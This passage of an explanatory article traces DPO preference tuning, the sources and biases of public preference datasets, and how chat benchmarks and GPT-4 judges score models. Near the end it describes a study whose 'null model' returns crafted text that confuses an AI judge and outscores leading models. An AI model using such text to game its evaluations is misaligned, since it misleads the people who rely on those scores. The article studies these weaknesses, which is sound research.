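| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (percent won) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Without SFT, the model never learned the chat format and, after finishing its answer, kept printing the markers that separate turns. A second round of SFT on the best answers lowered both scores, so DPO's advantage depended on contrasting good answers with worse ones, not only on seeing good ones.

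Tunstall and colleagues describe DPO's gain as large on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, however, it was only 0.4 points, and each score has an uncertainty of about 1.2 points. The benefit became clearer with more training, and the final model, after three passes, won 90.6 percent of its comparisons. It did so despite obvious overfitting, as the model ranked the pairs in its training data perfectly after a single pass. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, written that November, Lambert warned that small MT-Bench differences between training lengths may be noise.

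The Zephyr team chose not to address safety. When Ivison and colleagues gave the model prompts designed to elicit toxic text, 64 percent of its output was toxic, compared with none of Llama 2 Chat's.

### Tülu 2 takes DPO to 70 billion parameters

Zephyr left open whether DPO would work on a much larger model. Ai2 and the University of Washington answered this in November 2023 with Tülu 2. They fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes on 326,154 examples, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings. For the largest model, the DPO stage took about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips. Lambert, who joined the project late, wrote on Interconnects that the project's first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded with settings copied from Zephyr, and that no first run in his career had succeeded before.

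The table shows each model's scores before and after DPO, as reported by Ivison and colleagues.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (percent won) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
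| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

DPO made the models much better at chat, as judged by GPT-4, and hardly changed their knowledge. The largest became the best open model on MT-Bench. But it got so much worse in languages other than English that its average over seven tests dropped from 73.8 to 72.1. Ivison and colleagues attribute the fall to training data that was mostly English and suggest adding other languages to both stages of training.

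Longer answers may explain some of the chat gains, because GPT-4 tends to favor them and the 70-billion-parameter model's answers became 40 percent longer. But length probably doesn't explain all of the gains, since the smallest Tülu 2 model won almost as often as Zephyr (85 percent versus 86) with answers about half as long.

GPT-4 had rated the training pairs and also judged both chat benchmarks, which Lambert called a possible "hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". DPO may have trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly rather than answers that people prefer. The best evidence against this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Lambert says the largest Tülu 2 model finished only a couple of rating points below GPT-3.5 there.

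### Which causes mattered most?

Zephyr introduced a new base model, new preference data and new settings at the same time, so we can't tell from its success alone which of them had been missing. Tülu 2 narrows the possibilities because Ai2 kept only Zephyr's preference data and DPO settings. It used a different base model, different SFT data and its own code, written in the JAX framework instead of Hugging Face's TRL. Chat scores improved again, so DPO didn't need Mistral 7B or TRL to work.

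The two recipes share both data and settings, which makes their effects hard to separate. A comparison that Lambert presented in 2024 gives some direct evidence that the data mattered. DPO on UltraFeedback improved a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model more than DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons. Anthropic's dataset was already public when the DPO paper came out, and Rafailov and colleagues had used it. Open groups therefore had preference data all summer, but none that produced such a visible gain.

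Xwin-LM, a model trained with PPO, shows why publishing the settings mattered. It came out in September 2023, before Zephyr. Its 70-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and still narrowly led Tülu 2 there in November. But Lambert notes that it had no paper and no details of its training, so other groups had nothing to copy. Ai2 could repeat Zephyr's DPO stage within weeks because the settings were public.

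DPO needs less memory than PPO because it loads two models instead of four. Since the reference model never changes, developers can also compute its probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. The saving matters most for large models. Lambert reported that when using PPO, a 70-billion-parameter policy and a second model of that size barely fit on the kind of cluster that trained Tülu 2. Latent Space's *RLHF 201* called DPO the "GPU Poor" version of RLHF.

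DPO's saving in computing time is less obvious. A Zephyr run used 32 to 64 chip-hours for 7 billion parameters, while the PPO step in DeepSpeed-Chat used about 86 for 13 billion. Allowing for model size, these figures are similar, though the runs used different amounts of data. DPO's greater practical advantage was probably that it needed little trial and error. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also emphasizes simpler code and more stable training. Still, DPO was as simple and needed as few computing resources in May as in October, so these advantages explain why people wanted to use it but not when they succeeded.

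The timing suggests that library support did not trigger DPO's adoption. Public libraries added DPO soon after the paper appeared, and the loss takes only a few lines of code, but no popular model used it for months. Software mattered more once there was a recipe worth repeating. Hugging Face published the code and settings behind Zephyr as *The Alignment Handbook*, a set of training scripts and configuration files built on TRL.

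In January 2024 the Handbook's team posted new reproductions of both Zephyr stages. The model list on Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page includes a full version and a QLoRA version, which gave people with less memory a starting point too. By May 2025, 5,172 GitHub users had starred the code and 442 had copied it, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. These numbers measure interest better than use, since starring a project takes one click.

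The order of events suggests that people wanted to use DPO because of its low cost, and that UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings made it work on the first try. The Handbook then spread a recipe that had already succeeded. No one has tested this explanation, for example by running Zephyr's settings on the preference data available in June 2023.

### DPO as the baseline

Other DPO models soon followed, including Intel's Neural Chat and StableLM Zephyr. Researchers also began to modify the loss, since they could easily test a new version by keeping the model and the preference pairs, changing a line or two of code and comparing the scores. One variant, ORPO, adds a preference term to the SFT loss, combining the two stages. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so that long answers gain no automatic advantage. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research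 in the Wild*, call the result an "algorithm zoo". Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

DPO also remained in Ai2's recipes as they grew. For *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 released DPO checkpoints at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each trained after SFT and before a final stage of reinforcement learning. In 2025, Ai2's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 still used DPO after SFT, by then applying it to worked reasoning as well as chat answers.

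## Where did public preference data come from, and whose judgments does it record?

DPO trains a model on preference pairs, which are pairs of answers that a judge has already compared. Training pushes the model toward the answers the judge preferred. For the public datasets, the judges were mostly crowdworkers in the United States, people voting on websites, and GPT-4.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

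HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") was the only large general preference dataset available at the end of 2022. Anthropic collected it for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers held text conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and saw two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help or advice, picked the more helpful and honest reply, and continued the conversation from it. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, so training treats the other reply as the better one. Workers also marked how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences, which left about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and counted the remaining ones equally.

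Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It chose its regular workers by reading samples of their writing, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and did not screen them by the quality of their labels. Roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the data. When Anthropic's researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. OpenAI's contractors had agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

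Anthropic surveyed 28 of the workers who regularly labeled its preference data. Nineteen were white, 20 had a college or graduate degree, and none was 55 or older. Workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, even though the instructions warned them about invented websites.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the harmlessness half of their data shows a model what not to say, but rarely how to respond well to a harmful request, a skill they compare to hostage negotiation. They think this is part of the reason their models had trouble being both helpful and harmless.

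They published the comparisons anyway and argued that other labs should do the same. They wrote that language models can do harm, but that they saw no similar reason to withhold alignment data. They also thought researchers alone shouldn't decide how AI models behave, and suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build such datasets.

### Votes from Reddit and Chatbot Arena

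Some public preference data came from websites, which already had millions of user judgments that nobody had to pay for. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) pairs two comments on the same Reddit post and treats the one with more votes as the better answer. A second version, SHP-2, added Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Hugging Face built a preference dataset from Stack Exchange alone.

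Votes are plentiful but hard to interpret. A Reddit user can upvote a joke without thinking that an assistant should have told it. Because the answers are comments written by people, these datasets also contain few of the mistakes that language models make, a problem they share with the OpenAssistant volunteers' rankings.

Chatbot Arena avoids this problem because its visitors vote on answers from two models. The site mainly ranks models, but its operators also released batches of votes in 2023 and 2024 that others could train on. To turn these votes into pairs, Ivison and colleagues removed ties. They also removed longer conversations, because the two models' conversations diverge after the first turn and the visitor votes on the whole exchange. That left 20,465 pairs from the first batch and 34,269 from the second.

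### HelpSteer and the price of a human label

NVIDIA continued to pay people for labels. For its 2023 HelpSteer dataset, annotators scored each answer separately on several qualities, so users of the data can decide how to combine the scores. HelpSteer2-Preference later added direct comparisons to the ratings, and HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) covers more kinds of task and more languages. According to Lambert, these are the largest recent human preference datasets released for language models.

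Few others followed NVIDIA, mainly because of the cost. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs roughly $5 to $20, and one AI label less than a cent. The human price evidently varies widely with the task and the annotator. AlpacaFarm paid only about 30 cents per human label, though that was still 50 times the price of its AI labels.

Companies such as Scale AI sell this work under contract. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. At his prices, it buys between 25,000 and 100,000 comparisons. The vendor delivers them in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer usually discards more of the early batches than the later ones, while the two sides are still settling what they want. A team without a working training pipeline at the start can't tell in time whether the data is helping. The default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, so a group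 that can afford human preferences may still be unable to share them.

### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr and Tülu 2, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Its 63,967 prompts came from six existing collections (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). About 20,000 came from ShareGPT conversations, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two sets of machine-written instructions. FLAN, a large collection of language tasks, supplied most of the rest. The remainder came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on a false assumption.

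For each prompt, the team collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4. The pool included large and small versions of the same model family. If only strong models had written in a certain style, a reward model could have learned to reward that style instead of quality. The team also added an instruction to each request, such as to be truthful, to make the answers more varied.

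GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. To keep the standard constant, the prompt contained a description of each score and all four answers side by side. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for every score. In a separate step, it critiqued each answer individually and gave it a single overall score. The dataset therefore contains two kinds of rating for each of its 255,864 answers, and they don't always match.

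DPO can't use these scores directly, so someone has to turn them into pairs. One way is to average each answer's scores on the four criteria and label the answer with the highest average as chosen. Suppose answer A gets 5 for following instructions, 5 for helpfulness, 3 for truthfulness and 3 for honesty, and answer B gets 3, 3, 5 and 4. A wins by 4.0 to 3.75, although B is more truthful. The pair records only that A is better, just as it would if A had scored 5 on everything and B had scored 1.

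*Helpful or Safe?*, a conference paper about this conversion, argues that allowing only one winner per prompt forces a choice of values whenever helpfulness and safety conflict. Safety isn't among the four criteria, so an answer that fully complies with a dangerous request can do well on all of them, while a refusal is likely to lose points for helpfulness. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add safety-oriented conversations, and warned that models trained on the data could still misbehave when someone tries to make them.

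To check GPT-4's judgment, the team had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 percent of the time, and the students agreed with one another between 55 and 58 percent of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 matched a student's judgments as well as another student did. Random guessing would give 33 percent agreement.

### Errors that others found

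Argilla, a data-labelling software company, was preparing a model called Notus when it sorted UltraFeedback's chosen answers by rating and noticed that some of the best-rated ones were poor. It then compared the overall scores with GPT-4's written critiques and found that some answers with the dataset's highest score had very negative critiques. The pairs Hugging Face had published for Zephyr had the same problem, even though the Zephyr paper describes choosing answers by their average rating.

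Argilla published a corrected version that ignores the overall score and averages the four criteria. In their main comparison of datasets, Ivison and colleagues trained one model on pairs chosen by the overall score and another on pairs chosen by the averaged scores. The model trained on the averaged scores did slightly better, averaging 61.0 across their benchmarks compared with 60.3. Both models used a copy of the data that Argilla had already cleaned, so the original errors may have lowered performance by more than this difference.

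The other problem was that UltraFeedback contained questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, so a model could train on questions later used to test it. Lambert, posting as natolambert in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, reported that this affected Zephyr and a model Ai2 was building, and that it probably inflated their scores. A reply asked for a list of affected models, but the discussion later closed because nobody had added to it. Argilla released another version without these prompts, according to Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* page.

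The boost may have been small. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on the 811 TruthfulQA pairs alone, its truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 55.7. But a set that small allows few training updates, so the pairs may still have had an effect on models that trained on all of UltraFeedback several times.

### Fourteen datasets on one model

Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets that cover all of these sources, counting UltraFeedback twice because its pairs were made in two ways. The table shows 11 of the 14. For each dataset, they used DPO to train the same model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT. Nectar, which appeared in November 2023 with the model Starling-7B, also consists of AI feedback.

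| Dataset | Judge | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four criteria averaged | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
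| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Stack Exchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | Website votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, AI labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Paid annotators | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
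| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Website votes | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Website votes | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The remaining three datasets each had fewer than 13,000 pairs and averaged about 57. None of the 14 datasets changed the model's factual knowledge score by more than a point.

UltraFeedback's lead doesn't come from its size. When Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, HH-RLHF averaged 57.8 and Nectar 58.4. HelpSteer did about as well as the full HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the data. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have separate scores for separate qualities, which Ivison and colleagues think is why both do well for their size.

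The quality of the answers seems to matter less than the choice of prompts. Three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with answers only from the strongest, middling or weakest models in the pool, led to averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. Prompts from ShareGPT helped most with instruction following, and those from FLAN helped most with truthfulness.

The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 is a better judge than people, because the human and AI datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their judges. The closest comparison is AlpacaFarm, where the AI-labelled version won by 0.7 points but had twice as many pairs. GPT-4 also judges some of the tests, including two of the three for instruction following. Without that whole category, UltraFeedback still leads HH-RLHF by 2.1 points, down from 2.9.

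Training on votes from real Arena users made the model better at following instructions but much worse on safety, with the 2024 set lowering its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Another possible explanation is that they vote against refusals, which the safety score covers along with toxic text. People who type a risky prompt into a chatbot website presumably want an answer, and a model trained on votes against refusals will learn to refuse less. The combined score doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, visitors to a website judge an answer by what they wanted from it, and have no reason to consider anyone it might harm.

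### When many models learn one judge's taste

Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Notus were trained on GPT-4's judgments in the UltraFeedback dataset. Cui and colleagues, who created the dataset, acknowledge that language models can favor answers for their length, style or position in the prompt. Training on such judgments can turn a slight bias into a strong one.

Suppose a judge faces two equally good answers and picks the longer one 60 percent of the time. In the logistic model behind DPO, this corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With Zephyr's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the longer one 98 percent of the time. Actual training may not reach that point, but it moves toward it.

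The same calculation applies to human annotators. If 60 percent of them prefer warm answers and 40 percent prefer terse ones, the optimal policy almost always gives warm answers. So human data doesn't preserve minority preferences either, and a dataset that relies mainly on 20 crowdworkers can hardly represent people in general. Lambert lists several biases that people pass on to models through their labels, including a preference for flattery and long answers.

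Using one model as the judge adds a different risk. When many people label a dataset, their individual quirks partly cancel out, but GPT-4 applies the same quirks to every pair. If every group trains on those pairs, their models will share those quirks, and comparing the models with one another won't reveal them.

Cui and colleagues' own tests suggest that such quirks exist. They trained a model with PPO against a reward model based on UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4 and people compare its answers with those of older OpenAI models (text-davinci-003 on one test set and GPT-3.5 Turbo on two others). Averaged over all three sets, GPT-4 gave the new model 67 percent of the wins and people gave it a similar 64 percent. But on prompts from UltraChat, GPT-4 favored it in 61 percent of cases and people in only 46 percent. On Evol-Instruct prompts, people favored it more often than GPT-4 did, in 68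 percent of cases compared with 57. Each test set had at most 100 pairs, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but they show how a judge can agree with people on average and differ from them on particular kinds of request.

GPT-4's training is as closed as that of the model that generated Alpaca's training data. Anthropic could describe its crowdworkers, but nobody outside OpenAI can trace GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback back to the people who shaped them.

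### The same datasets in 2026

By late 2025, UltraFeedback was no longer the best public option. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open datasets that appear often in research papers. The study ran DPO with the same settings on two SFT models, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen 2.5 7B, and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
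|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 preference mix | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mix (a dataset named after the training method) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |

The Tülu 3 mix came first on both models. Its largest lead over UltraFeedback was in instruction following on the Llama model and in coding on the Qwen model. The human-labelled HelpSteer ranked at or near the bottom. It is small, and Djuhera and colleagues rated 35 percent of its prompts as average or worse, often because the request was vague.

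Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels by scoring every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, its scores matched the published label only 70 to 80 percent of the time. They treat the other pairs as misordered, which may be too harsh, since the reward model was itself trained on preference data and human annotators agree with each other no more often than this. But filtering seems to help. The team kept pairs with good prompts, useful topics and a consistent preference, and called the result UltraMix. It is 30 percent smaller than the Tülu 3 mix, and models trained on it scored higher on key benchmarks. Because the team filtered on several signals at once, we can't say how much of the gain came from removing doubtful labels.

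The older datasets are still in use. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) studies how $\beta$ affects the size of DPO's updates. The main experiments use HelpSteer3, but others use UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Familiar data suits a question about the loss function because readers can compare the results with earlier work. It is less suitable for building a good assistant. Lambert says preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and UltraFeedback's answers come from 2023 models such as Alpaca and Vicuna.

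Little new human data is available to replace these sets. Lambert writes in his book that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8*, he says that "very few" do, and that the best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which support its open Nemotron models. The lecture's wording fits the record better, because in 2023 OpenAssistant published its volunteers' rankings, explained how it had gathered them, and trained models on them. Anthropic also described in detail how it collected HH-RLHF, but it did not release the models trained on that data.

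The shortage limits what outsiders can check. A lab may publish a description of how its model should behave, as OpenAI does. But Lambert points out that without the annotators' instructions and labels, nobody else can trace how that description became data or tell whether the data produced the behavior.

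## How did public benchmarks and reward models decide what counted as better?

Once open groups could train on preference pairs, they needed to know whether the training had worked. Most existing tests used short answers that a program could check, so they were poor measures of conversational ability. In 2023, LMSYS released MT-Bench and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and the Stanford group behind Alpaca released AlpacaEval. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both gained their reputations largely through their results on these tests.

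### How the three chat benchmarks produce a score

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

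AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with a baseline model's instead of grading them on their own. For each of its 805 instructions, a GPT-4 judge sees both answers and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that equals the baseline gets 50 percent. The baseline was text-davinci-003 at first and later GPT-4 Turbo, which is why Zephyr could win about 90 percent of comparisons in 2023 while much stronger models scored below 50 percent a year later.

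Chatbot Arena converts its visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the reward model loss. On the scale that chess ratings use, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. The site fits all ratings together so that these probabilities match the recorded votes as closely as possible. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can get comparable ratings without ever meeting. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of votes. Gaps at the top are usually much smaller. In early September 2026 the leading model had 1507 points and the whole top ten had at least 1492, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. A 15-point lead means winning 52 percent of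 votes.

### Why preference tuning did well on them

LMSYS built its tests because people strongly preferred chat models to base models, while benchmarks such as MMLU hardly separated the two. On one of these tests, MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model scored 2.74, and fine-tuning it on only 3,000 selected conversations raised the score to 5.95. Training on 77 times as much text raised the MMLU score from 37.3 to 47.1 but the MT-Bench score only to 6.00. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues conclude from these results that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

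Preference tuning also mainly changes a model's style. DPO on any of the 14 public datasets barely changed factual knowledge, so preference tuning looks like a large advance on a chat benchmark but nearly useless on a knowledge test.

The scores that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) give for the largest model in *Tülu 3* show how much depends on the choice of test. DPO raised the model's average over ten tests from 77.5 to 79.6. About nine-tenths of that gain came from AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 30.4 to 49.8. Scores on the other nine tests rose by an average of about a quarter of a point, and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9.

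Training for longer can widen this gap. As Ivison and colleagues continued training models with PPO, AlpacaEval scores kept improving, but scores fell on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. A team that watched only AlpacaEval would have picked a later checkpoint that was worse on both other tests.

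The chat gains could still be real improvements, since people care how an assistant writes. The MT-Bench paper recommended using both kinds of test, but many early announcements led with the chat scores.

### Length bias and its correction

AlpacaEval's developers knew from the start that GPT-4 tended to choose longer answers. They did not correct for this because the human annotators in their data had a similar preference. The bias became a problem once model developers started competing for places on the leaderboard.

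In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how verbosity affects win rates by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 percent of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7 to 24.4 percent when it was asked for detail, well above the 15.8 percent that a version of GPT-4 scored with ordinary answers.

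Their correction estimates how much of each verdict comes from length and removes that part. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, they fit the judge's verdicts with

$$P(m \text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The term $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the difference in overall quality. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. Because the tanh function flattens out, each extra sentence matters less than the one before. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline. After fitting, the researchers set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. If a model wins 65 percent of comparisons, the value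 inside the logistic function is 0.62. If length accounts for 0.5 of that, the remaining 0.12 gives a corrected win rate of 53 percent.

With the correction, the spread for GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6 percent. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places. One of them was a version of Mistral that Snorkel had trained with DPO and entered with the best of 16 answers per prompt. It had scored 34.9 percent, against 15.8 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with answers more than twice as long. After the correction, both scored about 30 percent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the bias. They don't claim that anyone did so on purpose, and DPO alone could easily have produced the effect, because it amplifies any preference for length in its training pairs.

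Papers on new preference methods then adopted the corrected score. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, combines improvements from several variants of DPO and measures its results with that score. But length is only one of the features a judge may favor. The correction also removes credit for both padding and useful detail, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

### How far can GPT-4 stand in for people?

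The main defense of these tests is that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 percent. Including ties lowers these figures to 66 and 63 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

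The six models ranged from a plain LLaMA to GPT-4, which made many of the comparisons easy. Agreement was close to 100 percent when one model was far better and about 70 percent when the two were similar. Researchers who test a new variant of DPO are usually comparing similar models, because the two differ by a line of code.

AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. Correcting for length raised it to 0.98, the highest of any automatic test that Dubois and his co-authors knew of. When they replaced GPT-4 as the judge with Claude 3 Opus and then Mistral Large, the order of five models stayed the same, so GPT-4's bias toward its own style did not determine that ranking. These results are good evidence that AlpacaEval can separate weak models from strong ones, but much weaker evidence that a one-point difference between two versions of the same model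 is meaningful.

GPT-4 also makes errors that a careful person would avoid. When LMSYS showed it two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict only 65 percent of the time. MT-Bench's pairwise version therefore runs each comparison in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as a tie. In 20 trials with mathematics problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, including on problems it could solve by itself. Giving it a reference solution cut this to three. A later judge, GPT-4o, did little better on the hard questions in *JudgeBench* (2024), where it picked the better answer 57 percent of the time when prompted to write its own answer first.

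*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same irrelevant text for every prompt. This model matched or beat the best verified results on three benchmarks, including Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 prompts and an AI judge.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (percent won) | 86.5 | 57.5 |
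| Arena-Hard-Auto (percent won) | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, first question only | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers had to craft text that would confuse the judge, since constant answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons, but they didn't need to see the test prompts. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce text that confuses the judge, so the result doesn't discredit the scores of Zephyr or Tülu 2. But it shows that a high score alone can't prove that a model answers questions, and that anyone who relies on an automatic leaderboard has to trust the people who submit to it.

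### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Human votes avoid that attack, and researchers came to treat Chatbot Arena as the standard that automatic tests should match. The site began as a Berkeley research project and had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, mostly by selling detailed evaluations to AI labs whose models it ranks and to other companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

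In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well on Arena's leaderboard. Arena later said the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version Meta had published on Hugging Face and tightened its rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), appeared the same month and argued that the problem went well beyond one model. Companies could test variants on the site under anonymous names and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and the study found no academic lab that had done the same. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

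Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. The Cohere team tested this by submitting the same small model twice, and it got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical models' ratings were within each other's margin of error, which is correct. It also rejected the paper's simulation, in which private testing could add as much as 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on that simulation, argues that the result depends entirely on the assumed differences between the variants. The paper's own figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena's own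 estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it said even this gain would disappear as new votes arrived.

The two sides are partly describing different situations. Arena's estimate is for identical variants, where the top scorer leads only by luck and new votes erase the lead. If the variants really differ, the chosen one will keep its lead. Arena considers this a benefit because its tests have helped a company find its best model. But "best" here means most liked by Arena's visitors, and a company that tests 27 variants can fit their taste more closely than a university that tests one. Even 11 points can matter when the top ten models are within 15 points of each other. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address whether choosing among dozens of variants encourages companies to game the ranking.

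Access to data raises a similar concern. A developer whose model appears on Arena can collect the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 percent of Arena's data, 68 times the combined share of Ai2, Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and similar groups. The researchers also fine-tuned models on different mixtures and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent lifted the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the gain might not carry over to its leaderboard.

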